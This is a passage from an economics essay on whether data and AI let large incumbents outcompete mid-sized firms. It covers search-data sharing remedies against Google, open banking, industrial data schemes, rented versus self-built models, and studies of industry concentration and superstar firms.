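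Abbott and Marar argue in *Is Data Really a Barrier to Entry?* (2026) that data is an ordinary expense rather than a barrier to entry. They count a cost of entry as a barrier only if it hinders entry in a way that leaves consumers worse off than they would be under a remedy. In their view, new AI developers can raise money and then buy data, license it, collect it from the web or generate it. They point out that OpenAI had a commanding lead in September 2023, yet by November 2024 seventeen laboratories had models that outperformed its GPT-4.

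Abbott (2026), in *AI, Antitrust, and the Mirage of Data Dominance*, also argues that compulsory sharing would weaken firms' incentive to collect, clean and label data, and that its legal and technical costs would fall hardest on small firms. The two works have the same author, so they count as one opinion.

The record of AI laboratories is weak evidence about banks or insurers, because a new laboratory can train a model on the public web, which doesn't contain banks' loan outcomes. The argument that large incumbents will pull further ahead also doesn't require a barrier in Abbott and Marar's sense. A mid-sized insurer that prices risks slightly worse than the leader could stay in the market for decades without closing the gap.

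The effect of mandatory sharing on a firm's incentive to collect data depends on how the firm gets that data. A bank records repayments because it has to, and would keep doing so if it had to share them. A hospital that pays radiologists to label 50,000 scans might stop if its rivals could use the labels too.

### What click data adds to a search engine

Web search offers the best test, because Google has far more data than its rivals and researchers have measured what the data is worth. A search engine records what people type, which results they see and which they click, and uses those records to rank results. Rivals can read the same web pages but cannot see which ones Google's users clicked.

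In *Sources of Market Power in Web Search* (2026, first circulated in 2025), Allcott, Castillo and colleagues measured the value of click data using internal records from Microsoft's Bing. They followed, for twelve months each, 43,991 search terms that Bing had not seen in the previous year. People click less on a news story as it ages, whatever the search engine does, so to isolate the effect of data they counted only the changes in clicks that came from Bing replacing its top result.

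Under their formula, each time the number of searches for a term doubles, the share of searchers who click the top result rises by roughly half a percentage point. If Bing had Google's data, its average rate would rise from 23.5% to 24.8%.

Smaller search engines should gain more than Bing from Google's data. Under the same formula, an engine with a hundredth of Bing's data would have a click rate of about 20%, and Google's data would raise it by nearly five points, compared with 1.3 for Bing. This extrapolation assumes that the small engine could use the data as well as Bing does. Rare searches matter even at Bing's size, since more than 38% of its searches are for terms entered fewer than 100 times in a year.

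Better results help a rival only if users respond to them. To test this, Allcott and colleagues recruited 2,354 desktop internet users, 96% of whom did most of their searching on Google, and recorded their searches with a browser extension. They randomly assigned these people to four groups:

- The control group carried on as before.
- The second group had to choose a search engine. Only 1.2% of its Google users picked Bing.
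- The third group got an offer of money, usually $10, to switch for two weeks. Among Google users offered $10, 58% moved to Bing, and a third of those stayed when the payments ended and they had to choose again.
- The fourth group got $10 to switch for two days, with no reminder to switch back. Among the Google users who accepted, Bing's share was still 46% two months later.

The extension reversed the order of Bing's ordinary results for some of the people who accepted the $10 to use Bing for two weeks. They rated Bing lower, but its share among them fell by only 3.4 percentage points. That estimate is too uncertain to distinguish from zero, and the data are consistent with a fall of up to nine points.

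Allcott and colleagues used these results to simulate the US desktop market, in which Google and Bing are nearly the only competitors.

| Scenario | Google's share |
|---|---|
| Current market | 88.9% |
| Google shares its click data with Bing | 88.9% |
| Chrome users must choose a search engine | 87.6% |
| Users judge both engines correctly, pay attention and can switch freely | 75.7% |
| The same, and Google shares its click data | 75.6% |
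| Bing is the default for two weeks, then users choose | 74.2% |

Data sharing makes almost no difference because it improves Bing only a little and most Google users never try Bing, so they would not notice the improvement. The effect remains small even with the strongest response to quality that the experiment allows. Allcott and colleagues call this part of their work speculative. It leaves out mobile phones and assumes that Google would not react. Three of the five researchers have worked at Microsoft Research, and a fourth has been a litigation consultant for Google.

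If these estimates are right, about a third of Google's lead over Bing comes from inattention and mistaken beliefs about Bing, and the rest comes from a real preference for Google. Equal data would barely reduce either part. Likewise, a mid-sized insurer that obtained the leader's records might narrow the productivity gap and still win few customers, because policyholders rarely compare the quality of claims handling before they buy.

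### Court and regulatory orders against Google

The European Union's Digital Markets Act (DMA), a law on the largest digital platforms, already requires Google to give other search engines anonymised data on searches, rankings and clicks. Google first offered this data in March 2024, and only one company took out a licence, buying a small sample. PPC Land, a trade publication on online advertising, found the reasons in the European Commission's decision. Google released a query only if at least 30 signed-in users had typed it in the previous 13 months. That rule, together with a second threshold, removed 90–100% of distinct queries and 30–40% of all searches. The data was on average 4.5 months old, and the full dataset for one quarter cost between €1.6 million and €9.9 million, depending on the buyer's revenue.

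The European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings* page describes the new terms it imposed on 16 July 2026 for Google's sharing of search data. Google must charge roughly what the sharing costs it, plus a return on the capital used. It must send the data about as quickly as it uses it internally, but no sooner than seven days after a search. Chatbots that search the web can also receive the data. Recipients may use it only to improve their search services, so they cannot train general-purpose AI models on it.

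The terms still exclude the smallest firms. An applicant needs at least 50,000 monthly users in the EU, and either two years of operation there or, if it is newer, more than €50 million of investment. It must also pass an independent audit before it gets any data and at least once a year afterwards. Legal access therefore brings its own fixed costs, which gives Abbott's objection about costs some force. DuckDuckGo, a smaller search engine, asks who will check the cost figures that Google reports, which help to set the price (Rijo, 2026, *Google faces no external audit on EU search data, DuckDuckGo says*).

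Google has appealed to the EU's General Court. It has also asked the court to suspend the orders, according to The News International's *Google challenges EU ruling that could open its search services to rivals* (2026). Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, told reporters that the rules would expose private searches to unfamiliar companies "without adequate anonymization", according to AP's *EU forces Google to share search data and open Android* (2026). Unless the court intervenes, data sharing starts in January 2027.

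In 2024, a US federal court ruled that Google was a monopolist that had broken competition law. A year later, it ordered Google to share some of its search index and user data with qualified competitors. Both sides appealed. Google wants the whole verdict overturned. Enforcers want it upheld, but they also want the appeals court to reverse a ruling that lets Google keep sharing advertising revenue with Apple and others, according to MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026). Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal* reports that the two sides asked for a hearing as soon as 9 December 2026. In October, Google was still objecting in the trial court that the enforcers' proposed measures went beyond the order.

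Nobody will be able to compare the simulation by Allcott and colleagues with real market shares for some time. The Commission's case also rests partly on the argument that click data helps Google's chatbot find and retrieve web pages better than rival chatbots can, which would extend Google's advantage into a newer market. The simulation does not include this effect.

### Open banking

Open banking rules let customers have their bank share their account records with another lender or an app. Britain introduced them for its nine largest banks in 2018. Open banking fits the argument about large incumbents better than web search does, because the data belongs to ordinary firms that charge for what they sell.

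*Customer Data Access and Fintech Entry* (Babina, Bahaj and colleagues, 2025) counts 49 countries that had adopted open banking policies. Investment in fintechs, companies that offer financial services through software, rose after adoption. Countries where people already trusted fintechs were more likely to adopt the policies, which makes it harder to tell how much of the increase the policies caused. In British records, consumers used open banking to get financial advice and credit, and small and medium-sized businesses used it to start borrowing from fintech lenders.

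In the model that Babina and colleagues fitted to the data, everyone benefits when apps use the records to give advice. When lenders use the records for credit, competition in the model increases, but borrowers who cost more to serve pay higher prices.

Suppose half of all borrowers cost a lender $6 per $100 lent and the other half cost $14. A lender that can't tell them apart charges everyone $10 to break even. Once it sees their account histories, it charges the safer half $4 less and the riskier half $4 more. Riskier borrowers gain little by refusing to share their histories, because safe borrowers have the most reason to share and a lender will assume that anyone who refuses is risky.

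He, Huang and Zhou (2023), in *Open Banking: Credit Market Competition When Borrowers Own the Data*, show in a model that giving rivals access to a bank's data could leave all borrowers worse off. Lenders compete hardest when they judge borrowers equally well. A fintech that already has better software may judge borrowers much better than the bank does once it also gets the bank's data. The bank then bids cautiously, because the customers it wins may be those the fintech turned down, and the fintech can charge more. The result depends on how much better than the bank the fintech becomes at judging borrowers.

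Open banking partly makes up for the smaller scale of a regional bank such as Zions. It gives the bank the history of each applicant who consents, which improves the decision on that applicant, but not the outcomes of millions of past loans that a national bank uses to train its model to recognize risky histories. The regional bank's own customers can also share their records with other firms. So far, the clearest beneficiaries of access are fintechs, which have software skills that many mid-sized banks lack.

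### Industrial data

Mid-sized manufacturers can also get data through a shared industry network or a legal right to data from machines. German carmakers, suppliers and software companies set up one such network, Catena-X, in 2021. Its members exchange data directly with one another under common rules, and each keeps its own records instead of sending them to a central store. They use the network for tasks such as tracing faulty parts and calculating a component's carbon footprint.

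A supplier with 400 employees can use a data-sharing network to learn which of its parts failed after they were installed in cars. This information helps predict defects, and the supplier could hardly get it alone. But the network mainly links buyers with suppliers, so it gives the supplier no general view of its competitors' production records. Joining also costs money, which a larger supplier can spread over more parts.

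Under the EU Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, a company that buys or leases a connected machine has a legal right to the data generated by using it. The company can also have the manufacturer send that data to another firm, such as an independent repairer. The recipient may not use the data to build a competing machine. Companies designated as gatekeepers under the Digital Markets Act, including Google's parent, Alphabet, cannot be recipients.

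The law gives a mid-sized factory a right to its own machines' records, which the machine-maker might otherwise have kept, but not to those of a competitor with fifty times as many machines. To benefit from data on that scale, the factory would need a service company that persuades many factories to share their records and trains a model for all of them. A mid-sized machine-maker may lose from the law, because its customers can now take their data to a rival repair service.

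These industrial schemes are young, and membership or legal rights are poor measures of whether they improve firms' AI. It would be better to compare defect rates or repair costs between similar firms that do and do not exchange data.

### Which data keeps its value elsewhere

Data is easiest to share when every firm records the same event in the same way, as with credit histories, fraud cases and clicks. A missed loan payment means much the same at any bank, and records of card fraud at one bank help others spot later cases.

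Many other records are of little use outside the firm that produced them. An insurer's log of when staff overruled its AI reflects that insurer's policies, forms and payout limits, so another insurer that trained on the log would partly learn to copy rules it doesn't use. The same is true of the settings for a production line built around one factory's equipment. Such data is the hardest for a rival to obtain, but the rival would gain little from it and can build up its own by recording its own work. Abbott makes a similar point about manufacturing, where the inputs that matter may come from the customer's own sensors, machines and maintenance records.

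Age also limits how a rival can use shared data. Search records that are 4.5 months old don't cover this week's news, and card-fraud records also go out of date quickly. Loan outcomes stay useful for longer because they take years to appear.

Most of the records that matter to rivals but are hard to share describe rare cases, which add the most to accuracy and are the easiest to trace to a person. Because of this privacy risk, Google's first dataset lost nearly all its unusual queries, and the Commission's new method still deletes searches that contain rare terms such as names and street addresses. Talus (2026), who chairs the EU's data protection board, warned the Commission that its way of anonymising search data might not be enough in other cases. When sharing claims records, for example, an insurer could hardly hide who owned the only fishing boat of its size to sink off a given port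 last year. A large incumbent's archive is hardest to match for such rare events, unless its smaller rivals trust one another enough to pool their cases under contract.

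## Whether rented AI models narrow the gap

A mid-sized insurer may not need to match the market leader's records if it can rent a model that a supplier has already trained to read claims letters well. It can then keep its own records for other uses. Whether this narrows the gap depends on how much advantage the leader still gets from its extra records once every firm can use the same model.

### What a firm's data is for

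Until a few years ago, a firm that wanted software to sort customer letters usually had to train it on thousands of letters labelled by hand. Suppliers now train general models on huge collections of text, images and code, and one such model can sort letters, summarise contracts or draft replies when given written instructions. Barr expects late adopters of AI to face a "cold start" because data-rich rivals have been improving their models all along, but a general model removes much of that handicap for work with ordinary text.

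*Market Power in Artificial Intelligence* (Gans, 2024) treats the markets for training data and input data as separate. Developers use training data to build a model, and users give the model input data to get an answer. A firm that rents a general model needs far less training data of its own, but as much input data as before.

The model's input is often a single customer's file. When a policyholder calls about a claim, software can search the insurer's records for the policy and earlier letters and add them to the prompt with the question, as context for the model. A mid-sized insurer has a complete file on each of its own customers, and the market leader's files on other people would hardly improve the answer.

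Some firms also fine-tune a model, which means training it further on their own examples. This takes fewer records than training from scratch. Suppose a firm must estimate 1,000 parameters from its records to train a new model, but only the equivalent of 50 to fine-tune a pretrained one. Under the formula for forecast error used earlier, a firm with 250,000 records has an error variance 16% lower than that of a firm with 5,000 if both train from scratch, but only 1% lower if both fine-tune the pretrained model.

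Firms also need records to check a model's work. To measure an error rate of about 5% to within one percentage point, an insurer needs roughly 1,800 claims that its staff have already settled, whether it handles 50,000 claims a year or 5 million.

| Use of the firm's own data | Example | Advantage of a larger archive |
|---|---|---|
| Training a model from nothing | Software that sorts letters | Often large |
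| Fine-tuning a ready-trained model | Replies in the firm's own style | Usually small |
| Context | The file of the customer who is calling | Very small |
| Checking results | Claims that staff have already settled | Small, except for rare errors |

General models help much less with predictions that depend on outcomes only the firm has seen, such as which borrowers repaid. A bank still has to learn to predict repayment and fraud from its own records or shared ones. Rented AI is therefore a better substitute for a large data archive in customer service or document work than in credit scoring, and this difference matters a good deal for Barr's comparison of two banks.

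### BloombergGPT

Bloomberg, the financial data company, built its own language model instead of renting one. BloombergGPT, announced in March 2023, has about 50 billion parameters. Roughly half of its training text came from financial documents that Bloomberg had collected over four decades, an archive few competitors could match. The model did better on finance tasks than general models of similar size.

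Later that year, researchers from Queen's University in Canada and JPMorgan ran GPT-4, OpenAI's general-purpose model, on several of the same public tests. GPT-4 beat BloombergGPT's published scores on most of them.

Bloomberg's specialised model lost its value quickly, but this doesn't show that its documents were worthless. OpenAI almost certainly spent far more on computing, so the comparison was between a large general model and a smaller specialised one. Bloomberg can also give the same documents to any general model as context, and they may be worth more that way.

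The OECD's policy brief *Artificial Intelligence markets* (June 2026) reports that the number of developers of language models rose from 9 in January 2024 to 47 in April 2026, and the number of active models from 22 to 453. It also reports that the number of developers offering the best performance available at a given price grew from two to eight in three years, and that each tends to hold that position for only a few months. A company that trains its own model now has to keep up with all these developers, or accept that its model will soon be worse than one its rivals can rent.

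### Cheaper computing and easier processing

The most relevant study of whether AI favours firms with more data distinguishes cheaper computing from better ways of turning raw data into something a firm can use, although the two often happen together.

Mihet, Rishabh and Gomes (2026), in *Is it AI or data that drives firm market power?*, model firms that use AI to extract knowledge from raw data. In the model, a firm with a lot of data and too little AI suffers from "informational entropy", where extra records overload it and worsen its results. For example, a distributor that puts sensors in every lorry may get more alerts than its staff can read and miss the few that matter.

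In this model, cheaper computing helps data-rich firms most because they have the most data to process. But access to processed data replaces some of the computing a firm would otherwise need, so firms with little AI can compete and concentration falls.

Mihet and colleagues tested both predictions on data from 2000 to 2023, using two events. In 2006 Amazon launched Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents out computing power over the internet, so firms no longer had to buy their own servers. In 2017 Google researchers introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which made it much easier to extract information from text. Neither event was a response to how ordinary firms were doing, so changes in those firms' fortunes afterwards are better evidence of cause than a simple correlation.

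The data supported both predictions. According to Firooz and colleagues' summary of the results, the launch of AWS favoured large, data-intensive firms with access to AI and raised concentration, while the transformer benefited small firms that used less AI and lowered concentration. In an earlier version of the paper, *Is It AI or Data That Drives Firm Growth?* (2025), Mihet and colleagues reported that access to processed data closed the performance gap between leaders and laggards in AI.

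Easier data processing could help firms that are behind. Suppose a leading insurer's analysts have already entered the details of 90% of its claims letters into a database, while a mid-sized rival has managed only 20%. If both rent a model that can do this for 95% of letters, the leader gains 5 percentage points and the rival gains 75. The leader still has more letters, but it is no longer the only one of the two that can use most of its letters.

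The evidence has two limits as a guide to rented AI today. The data end in 2023, about a year after ChatGPT came out, so they cover few firms that rented a general model for everyday work. A firm that rents such a model now also gets both cheaper computing and better processing. If both of the study's results still hold, these two changes have opposite effects, and the study does not show which effect is stronger.

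The economics blogger himaginary (2024), in *The Impact of Cloud Computing and AI on Industry Dynamics and Concentration*, summarises research on China by Yao Lu, Gordon Phillips and Jia Yang. They found that cloud computing lowered industry concentration, while AI raised it. AI had no effect on the entry of new firms, but it made large firms less likely to close. They argue that cloud computing spares small firms the cost of their own equipment, whereas AI also requires skill and a lot of data.

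The two studies conflict on cloud computing, but perhaps less on AI than they seem to. The Chinese firms that adopted AI in those years mostly had to supply their own data and specialists, as the large adopters of the AWS period did. A general model is already trained, so it should be closer to the transformer case.

### Whether better models replace a firm's data or add to it

A better rented model can narrow or widen the gap between a market leader and its rivals, even if it saves all of them money. Suppose a rented model saves every insurer 1% of revenue, and the leader saves another 0.5 points by connecting the model to its archive. A better model then saves everyone 2%. If the new model can do most of what the archive was needed for, the leader's extra saving might shrink to 0.2 points. But if it can also read old scanned files that earlier software couldn't, the extra saving might grow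 to 0.8 points.

BloombergGPT and the transformer result suggest a narrower gap. The main reason to expect a wider one is the unused data that Mayer-Schönberger describes in the IMF essay, since large firms presumably have more of it. But much of that data may be worthless, which would explain why nobody has used it.

Whether rented AI models narrow the gap probably depends on the task. Drafting a letter requires little of a firm's own data, so better models should make firms more alike at it. Pricing an unusual risk relies heavily on similar past cases, so a model that can search an insurer's files would help most at insurers with decades of records.

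### Downloadable models and the price of renting

Mid-sized firms can also choose between renting a closed model, which runs only on its supplier's terms, and using a downloadable one. Developers of downloadable, or open-weight, models publish the parameters, so any firm can run the model on its own computers or have a cloud company run it. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka calculated from benchmark scores that the best downloadable model was about three months behind the best publicly available closed ones. The downloadable model was Chinese, and the best American one was about six months behind, which matters to banks that would hesitate to use a Chinese model.

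For most mid-sized firms, a lag of three or six months is short compared with the time they need to put any model to work. Downloadable models also limit what suppliers of closed models can charge. But running a downloadable model in-house takes engineers and hardware, which brings back some of the fixed costs that renting avoids.

The price of renting language models, adjusted for quality, fell by nearly 80% between January 2024 and April 2026, according to the OECD brief. But agents use far more tokens per task than chatbots do, so the cost of using AI may still rise. For example, a task that cost $1 in January 2024 would cost about 20 cents at the April 2026 price, but about $2 if an agent used ten times as many tokens.

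Better rented models also make it less worthwhile for a firm to build its own. In the earlier build-or-rent example, building is worth more than renting only when a firm has more than $480 million of revenue. If the rented model saved 1.5% of revenue instead of 1%, that threshold would double to $960 million.

### Parity without a lead

A tool that every competitor can rent is unlikely to put any of them ahead. If all insurers rent the same claims assistant and save 1% of revenue, competition will tend to pass the saving on to policyholders, leaving the insurers no better off than before. Barr uses this reasoning to justify a cap of 0.65 on the scale factor of firms that only rent their AI.

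Parity still matters for the gap between firms, though. A mid-sized insurer that rents a claims assistant it would otherwise lack avoids falling behind, even if it never gets ahead. The objection weakens the case that renting AI will transform a firm's position in its market, but it also means that the leader gets no lead from rented tools.

Firms with equal access to a technology don't necessarily get equal results from it. *Firm Productivity and Learning with Digital Technologies* (Brand, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) studied how well nearly 100,000 firms used cloud computing, which they rent on broadly similar terms. It measured how busy the firms kept more than one billion virtual machines. A firm that rents ten machines but needs only four wastes most of the money it spends on them.

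*Firm Productivity and Learning with Digital Technologies* finds large and lasting differences in productivity between firms. The more productive firms adjusted better to swings in demand, watched their usage more closely and chose from a wider range of specialised machines. New users improved by 33% in their first year but took four years to reach a stable level. The firms that started out least efficient learned faster, which cut the differences between firms by 60%.

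If AI follows the same course as cloud computing, the gap from unequal skill would be widest in the first years after firms adopt it, and would then shrink a good deal without disappearing. But AI is changing faster than cloud computing did while firms were learning it. A tool may change several times in the four years a firm might need to learn it, which could keep laggards behind for longer or make the leaders' experience obsolete. The study also measures efficiency in using computers, which is only a small part of what a firm gets from AI.

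Each firm that rents a model also has to pay to integrate it. A firm with a few hundred employees and old software may struggle to afford this, and a cheaper model barely reduces the integration cost.

### Better terms for large buyers

Rivals can rent the same AI, but they may not get it on equal terms. Tan and Thelen (2026) describe how the big cloud suppliers seek long-term relationships with a few very large corporate clients, ideally from the Fortune 500, and increasingly run those clients' work on computers reserved for them. Such a client can expect engineers, customised models and discounts that a regional distributor won't get.

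A discount alone would make little difference at first. If a firm spends 0.5% of its revenue on AI fees, a 30% discount is worth 0.15% of revenue. If agents pushed the fees to 3% of revenue, the same discount would be worth 0.9%, about as much as the entire benefit of renting in the build-or-rent example. Smaller firms can partly make up for this by buying AI inside other software. Zions gets its main AI tools from nCino, and a software company that serves many banks can bargain with the model's developer for all of them.

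Access may be a bigger problem than price. The OECD brief warns that developers may offer their most capable models only to selected customers, which could favour large incumbents in cloud computing, cybersecurity and finance. A mid-sized bank would then be renting an older model than its largest rival uses. Downloadable models would limit this disadvantage, since they would also be only months behind the most capable ones, but a few months can matter in cybersecurity or trading.

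### Suppliers that learn from their customers

Dinneen and Vagle (2026), in *Replacement Through Knowledge Acquisition* on the legal site Lawfare, argue that AI developers could use what firms that rent their models type, upload and receive to build products that compete with those firms. They consider software, law and finance the most exposed, because staff in those industries give the model material that is close to the product itself. A software company's employees, for example, paste in the code that the company sells.

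OpenAI promises in its business contract not to use customers' content to "develop or improve" its services unless they agree, and Anthropic's contract bars it from training models on that content. Dinneen and Vagle find both promises vague. A developer might still be free to use summaries drawn from customers' conversations, or to build tests from them, and customers would struggle to detect a breach. Suppliers can also usually change their terms. In August 2026, Anthropic did not offer its leading model, Fable 5, to organisations that required it to keep none of their data. Anthropic said that it kept the data for safety work and did not train on it.

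The law gives firms limited protection against an AI supplier that uses their prompts to compete with them. Trade secret law requires a firm to identify a specific secret, but the value of millions of prompts may lie in the whole collection. US antitrust law mostly protects competition, and a supplier that enters its customer's market usually adds to competition there. A closer precedent comes from the EU, which investigated Amazon over claims that it used private data from sellers on its marketplace to compete with them. Amazon committed to stop.

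Dinneen and Vagle say it is unclear whether AI developers are doing any of this now. They also say it may not happen, because much of a firm's knowledge never appears in a prompt, competition among developers limits what any one of them can demand, and customers can use downloadable models or private clouds. Their claim that developers have an incentive to do it is plausible, but it is about what could happen.

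If AI suppliers learn from their customers' data, the gap between large and mid-sized firms could widen or narrow. Mid-sized firms are more exposed because large incumbents can negotiate stricter contracts and afford private systems. But suppliers also have more to learn from large incumbents. If a developer trained a specialised model on the claims records of the biggest insurers and sold it to everyone, smaller rivals would gain some of the leaders' know-how. Dinneen and Vagle mention that some customers might agree to let a developer train on their data in return for access to the specialised model. The insurer with the most to lose, whatever its size, would be one whose only advantage is rare knowledge, such as the specialist in fishing boats.

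### What smaller firms have gained so far

There is little direct evidence on whether small and mid-sized firms that rent generative AI win customers from larger ones. *Competition in the age of AI* (2026), an OECD paper, compares firms by their exposure to generative AI, meaning how much of their work it could affect. It finds signs of opportunities for smaller firms, and advantages for firms that already have stronger capabilities. These findings are compatible because a smaller firm can also be highly capable. But exposure does not measure how firms have used AI, and the paper calls this evidence descriptive.

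The same paper reports an active market for AI start-ups, with plenty of venture capital, but large incumbents often buy the start-ups. A purchase can turn a tool that all insurers could rent into one that only its new owner can use. It can also give the tool a bigger sales force and more customers.

Larger adopters of ChatGPT Enterprise use it less per employee, which is consistent with the idea that renting AI models gives smaller firms a fair chance to compete. But the usage data cover only listed companies, and heavy use doesn't necessarily win customers.

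Firooz and colleagues predict that further spread of AI will lower concentration in the US. In their model, specialised producers sell AI to all firms, so adopting it is a form of renting. Smaller adopters start to win share back from large incumbents once about 15% of firms use AI, and US adoption is already about 18%.

The turning point is a weak basis for a forecast because it is so close to the current rate that a small change in the model's assumptions could put it on the other side. The 18% also includes firms that have barely begun to use AI. The model also gives reason to doubt that cheap AI will erode large firms' profits. When falling AI prices drive adoption, the average markup keeps rising because adopters keep some of what they save.

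## How a cost advantage becomes a dominant market share

Even if every insurer rents the same AI model, the market leader may still have lower costs because it integrates the model better or gets more from its own records. The fifth premise of the argument that large incumbents will pull further ahead is that lower costs win the leader market share, which in turn enlarges its advantage. Economists studied both steps long before generative AI.

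### How readily buyers switch

How much market share a firm gains from a cost advantage depends mainly on how readily buyers switch suppliers. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If one firm's price falls by 1% relative to another's, its unit sales rise by about σ% relative to the other's. The more alike buyers consider the products, the higher σ is.

In the simplest model, σ is the same for every firm, and each firm charges σ/(σ − 1) times its unit cost, the cost of producing one more unit. The markup is therefore 1.25 when σ is 5 and about 1.05 when σ is 20. Because the markup never changes, a firm whose unit cost falls by 1% cuts its price by 1%. The ratio of two firms' sales in dollars is then

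S₁/S₂ = (c₂/c₁)^(σ − 1),

where S is a firm's sales and c its unit cost. The exponent is σ − 1 and not σ because the cheaper firm sells more units but gets less for each.

Suppose two firms start with equal sales, and AI then lowers one firm's unit cost to 1% below the other's. The table shows what happens in two cases: the gap stays at 1%, or it widens by 1% a year for ten years, to about 10%.

| | σ = 5 | σ = 20 |
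|---|---|---|
| Sales ratio with a 1% cost gap | 1.04 | 1.21 |
| Market shares with a 1% cost gap | 51:49 | 55:45 |
| Market shares after ten years of widening | 60:40 | 87:13 |

In a winner-take-most market, a small advantage brings its holder most of the sales, though rivals survive. In this example, a 1% gap doesn't make the market winner-take-most, even when buyers switch very readily. After the gap has widened for ten years, the market is winner-take-most if σ is 20, but not if it is 5.

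In the build-or-rent example, building AI saves 2% of revenue and renting saves 1%, so the cost gap is roughly 1%. With σ at 5, that gap would shift only about one percentage point of market share from the firm that rents to the firm that builds. A mid-sized firm can therefore be less profitable than the leader for years because of fixed costs, yet lose few customers.

The assumption of constant markups fits markets with many sellers better than markets with two. The formula still holds for any pair of firms in a larger market. If ten firms start with 10% each and one of them gains the same ten-year advantage over the other nine, its share rises to 14% when σ is 5 and to 42% when σ is 20.

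The formula probably overstates how much share a leader gains, because real firms tend to keep part of a cost saving as profit. *The Fall of the Labor Share and the Rise of Superstar Firms* (Autor, Dorn and colleagues, 2020) cites trade research finding that firms pass on less than the full change in their costs, and finds that larger US manufacturers have higher markups. If the leader in the example passed on only half its advantage, the shares after ten years would be 55:45 and 72:28.

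### When a lead feeds itself

If the leader installs a better claims system and its rival buys an equivalent two years later, the gap between them closes. A gap that widens every year needs a more lasting cause, and the usual candidates are data and reinvested profit.

In Jones and Tonetti's rough formula for the value of data, ten times as much data yields 15% more output from the same workers. Suppose data grows in proportion to sales and one firm sells twice as much as its rival. Its extra data then makes its unit cost about 4% lower than the rival's. If σ, the elasticity of substitution between the firms' products, is 5, that advantage supports a sales lead of only 18%, so the two-to-one lead shrinks. If σ is 20, it supports a lead of about 2.2 to one, so the lead grows.

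A lead starts to grow rather than shrink at a σ of about 17 or 18. Across the range of values for data that Jones and Tonetti consider plausible, this threshold is between 9 and 35. At a σ of 17 or 18, firms would charge only about 6% more than their unit cost. Autor and colleagues estimate average markups well above that in US manufacturing, which suggests that data alone would rarely make a lead there self-sustaining. The test assumes that firms learn only from their own data and that the value of data never levels off, and both assumptions favour the leader.

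How much a lagging firm can reinvest depends partly on σ. Suppose the two firms' combined sales stay at $100 million a year. When σ is 20, each firm starts with $2.5 million a year after unit costs to cover all its fixed costs. After ten years of a widening cost gap, the leader has $4.3 million a year and its rival $0.7 million, which may not pay for another AI project. When σ is 5, each starts with $10 million, and the rival still has $8 million after ten years. A mid-sized firm with distinctive products can therefore lose ground for a decade and still afford to catch up.

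### Superstar firms

The best-known evidence that sales have moved towards the most productive firms comes from research by Autor and colleagues on why labour's share of income, the part paid to workers, had fallen in the US and many other countries. They hypothesised that sales had shifted to "superstar firms", which are highly productive, have high markups and spend relatively little of their income on pay.

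Suppose one firm pays out 70% of the value it adds as wages and another pays out 50%. If they are the same size, labour's share across the two is 60%. If the second firm grows to 87% of their combined value added, labour's share falls to about 53%, although neither firm has changed the percentage it pays out.

Autor and colleagues tested the idea with 1982 to 2012 data from the US Economic Census, which surveys businesses every five years. The data covered 676 industries in manufacturing, retail, wholesale, services, utilities and transport, and finance. These sectors account for about 80% of US employment and output. For each industry they calculated the sales shares of the top four and top 20 firms, and the HHI.

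Concentration rose on average in all six sectors. The top four firms' share grew by about 2.3 percentage points every five years in retail and by about one point in manufacturing. Over thirty years, that adds up to about 14 points in retail and six in manufacturing.

In manufacturing, payroll's share of value added fell by 16 points. The shift of business between surviving firms accounted for 13 of those points, and falling labour shares at the average surviving firm accounted for three. The effects of firms opening and closing cancelled out. In the other five sectors, pay rose as a share of sales at the average surviving firm, but the shift towards firms with low labour shares lowered the overall share. Labour's share also fell most in the industries where concentration rose most, and this link was almost twice as strong in high-tech industries as in others.

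This pattern fits the fifth premise, because the sales went to particular firms. If every firm in an industry had become freer to raise its prices, labour's share should have fallen at most of them. But the split depends partly on the method. When Autor and colleagues divided up the change in other ways, falling labour shares within the largest firms accounted for more of it.

Barr also relies on their finding that industries with rising concentration had faster productivity growth. The relationship is statistically clear but weak. Across all six sectors, the correlation between growth in the top-four share and growth in sales per worker is about 0.16, so productivity growth accounts for only 2–3% of the variation in how fast industries became more concentrated.

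The study is also least reliable for banking, Barr's main example. Autor and colleagues advise caution about their results for finance, where output is hard to measure. Finance was also the only sector in which pay clearly rose as a share of sales.

A rising top-four share also does not mean that the same four firms stay on top. As Autor and colleagues note, one dominant firm could quickly replace another. An industry whose leader changes every few years can look as concentrated as one in which an incumbent keeps pulling ahead.

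### Technology, knowledge and a century of growth

Autor and colleagues suggest that globalisation or easier online price comparison may have made buyers more sensitive to price, which means a higher σ in the formula. If a leader's cost advantage stays at about 10% while σ rises from 5 to 20, its share rises from 60% to 87% without any new technology. They also consider technology that favours scale, such as Walmart's stock and supply-chain systems, where smaller retailers could hardly match its spending.

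In *Industry Concentration and Information Technology*, Bessen (2020) estimates that proprietary IT accounts for most of the growth in concentration, and that the top four firms in each industry benefit disproportionately. US firms invest about $250 billion a year in proprietary software, meaning systems they develop for their own use. Bessen's statistical method is designed to separate cause from correlation, so his estimates are stronger evidence than a simple comparison of industries. Studies by De Ridder and by Lashkari and colleagues also link earlier software to the growth of large firms.

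A related explanation is that know-how has spread more slowly from leading firms to the rest. Firooz and colleagues cite the economists Ufuk Akcigit and Sina Ates, who attribute rising concentration to this slowdown. Autor and colleagues measured the spread of know-how by how quickly later patents cite earlier ones, and found that concentration rose more in industries where citations had slowed.

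The two explanations may describe the same process, since a retailer that builds its own logistics software has no reason to show rivals how it works. Bessen (2018) argues that leading firms use proprietary systems to take share from smaller rivals and that the leaders' success reflects a slowdown in the spread of technical knowledge.

Software can't be the whole explanation, because concentration began to rise long before computers. In *100 Years of Rising Corporate Concentration*, Kwon, Ma and Zimmermann (2024) digitised a century of US tax statistics and found that the largest 1% of corporations held 70% of all corporate assets in 1931 and 97% in 2018. These corporations' share of sales rose from 60% in 1959 to 80% in 2018. Most of the rise came before the 1970s in manufacturing and mining, and later in services, retail and wholesale.

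Most of the gain went to the top 0.1% of firms, mainly at the expense of firms in the middle of the size range. Those middle firms were far smaller than the mid-sized companies in Barr's warning, so this is not direct evidence about the companies he meant. The US had 5.8 million corporations in 2010, so the top 0.1% contained about 5,800 of them, and a regional bank such as Zions would almost certainly be in that group.

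### National and local markets

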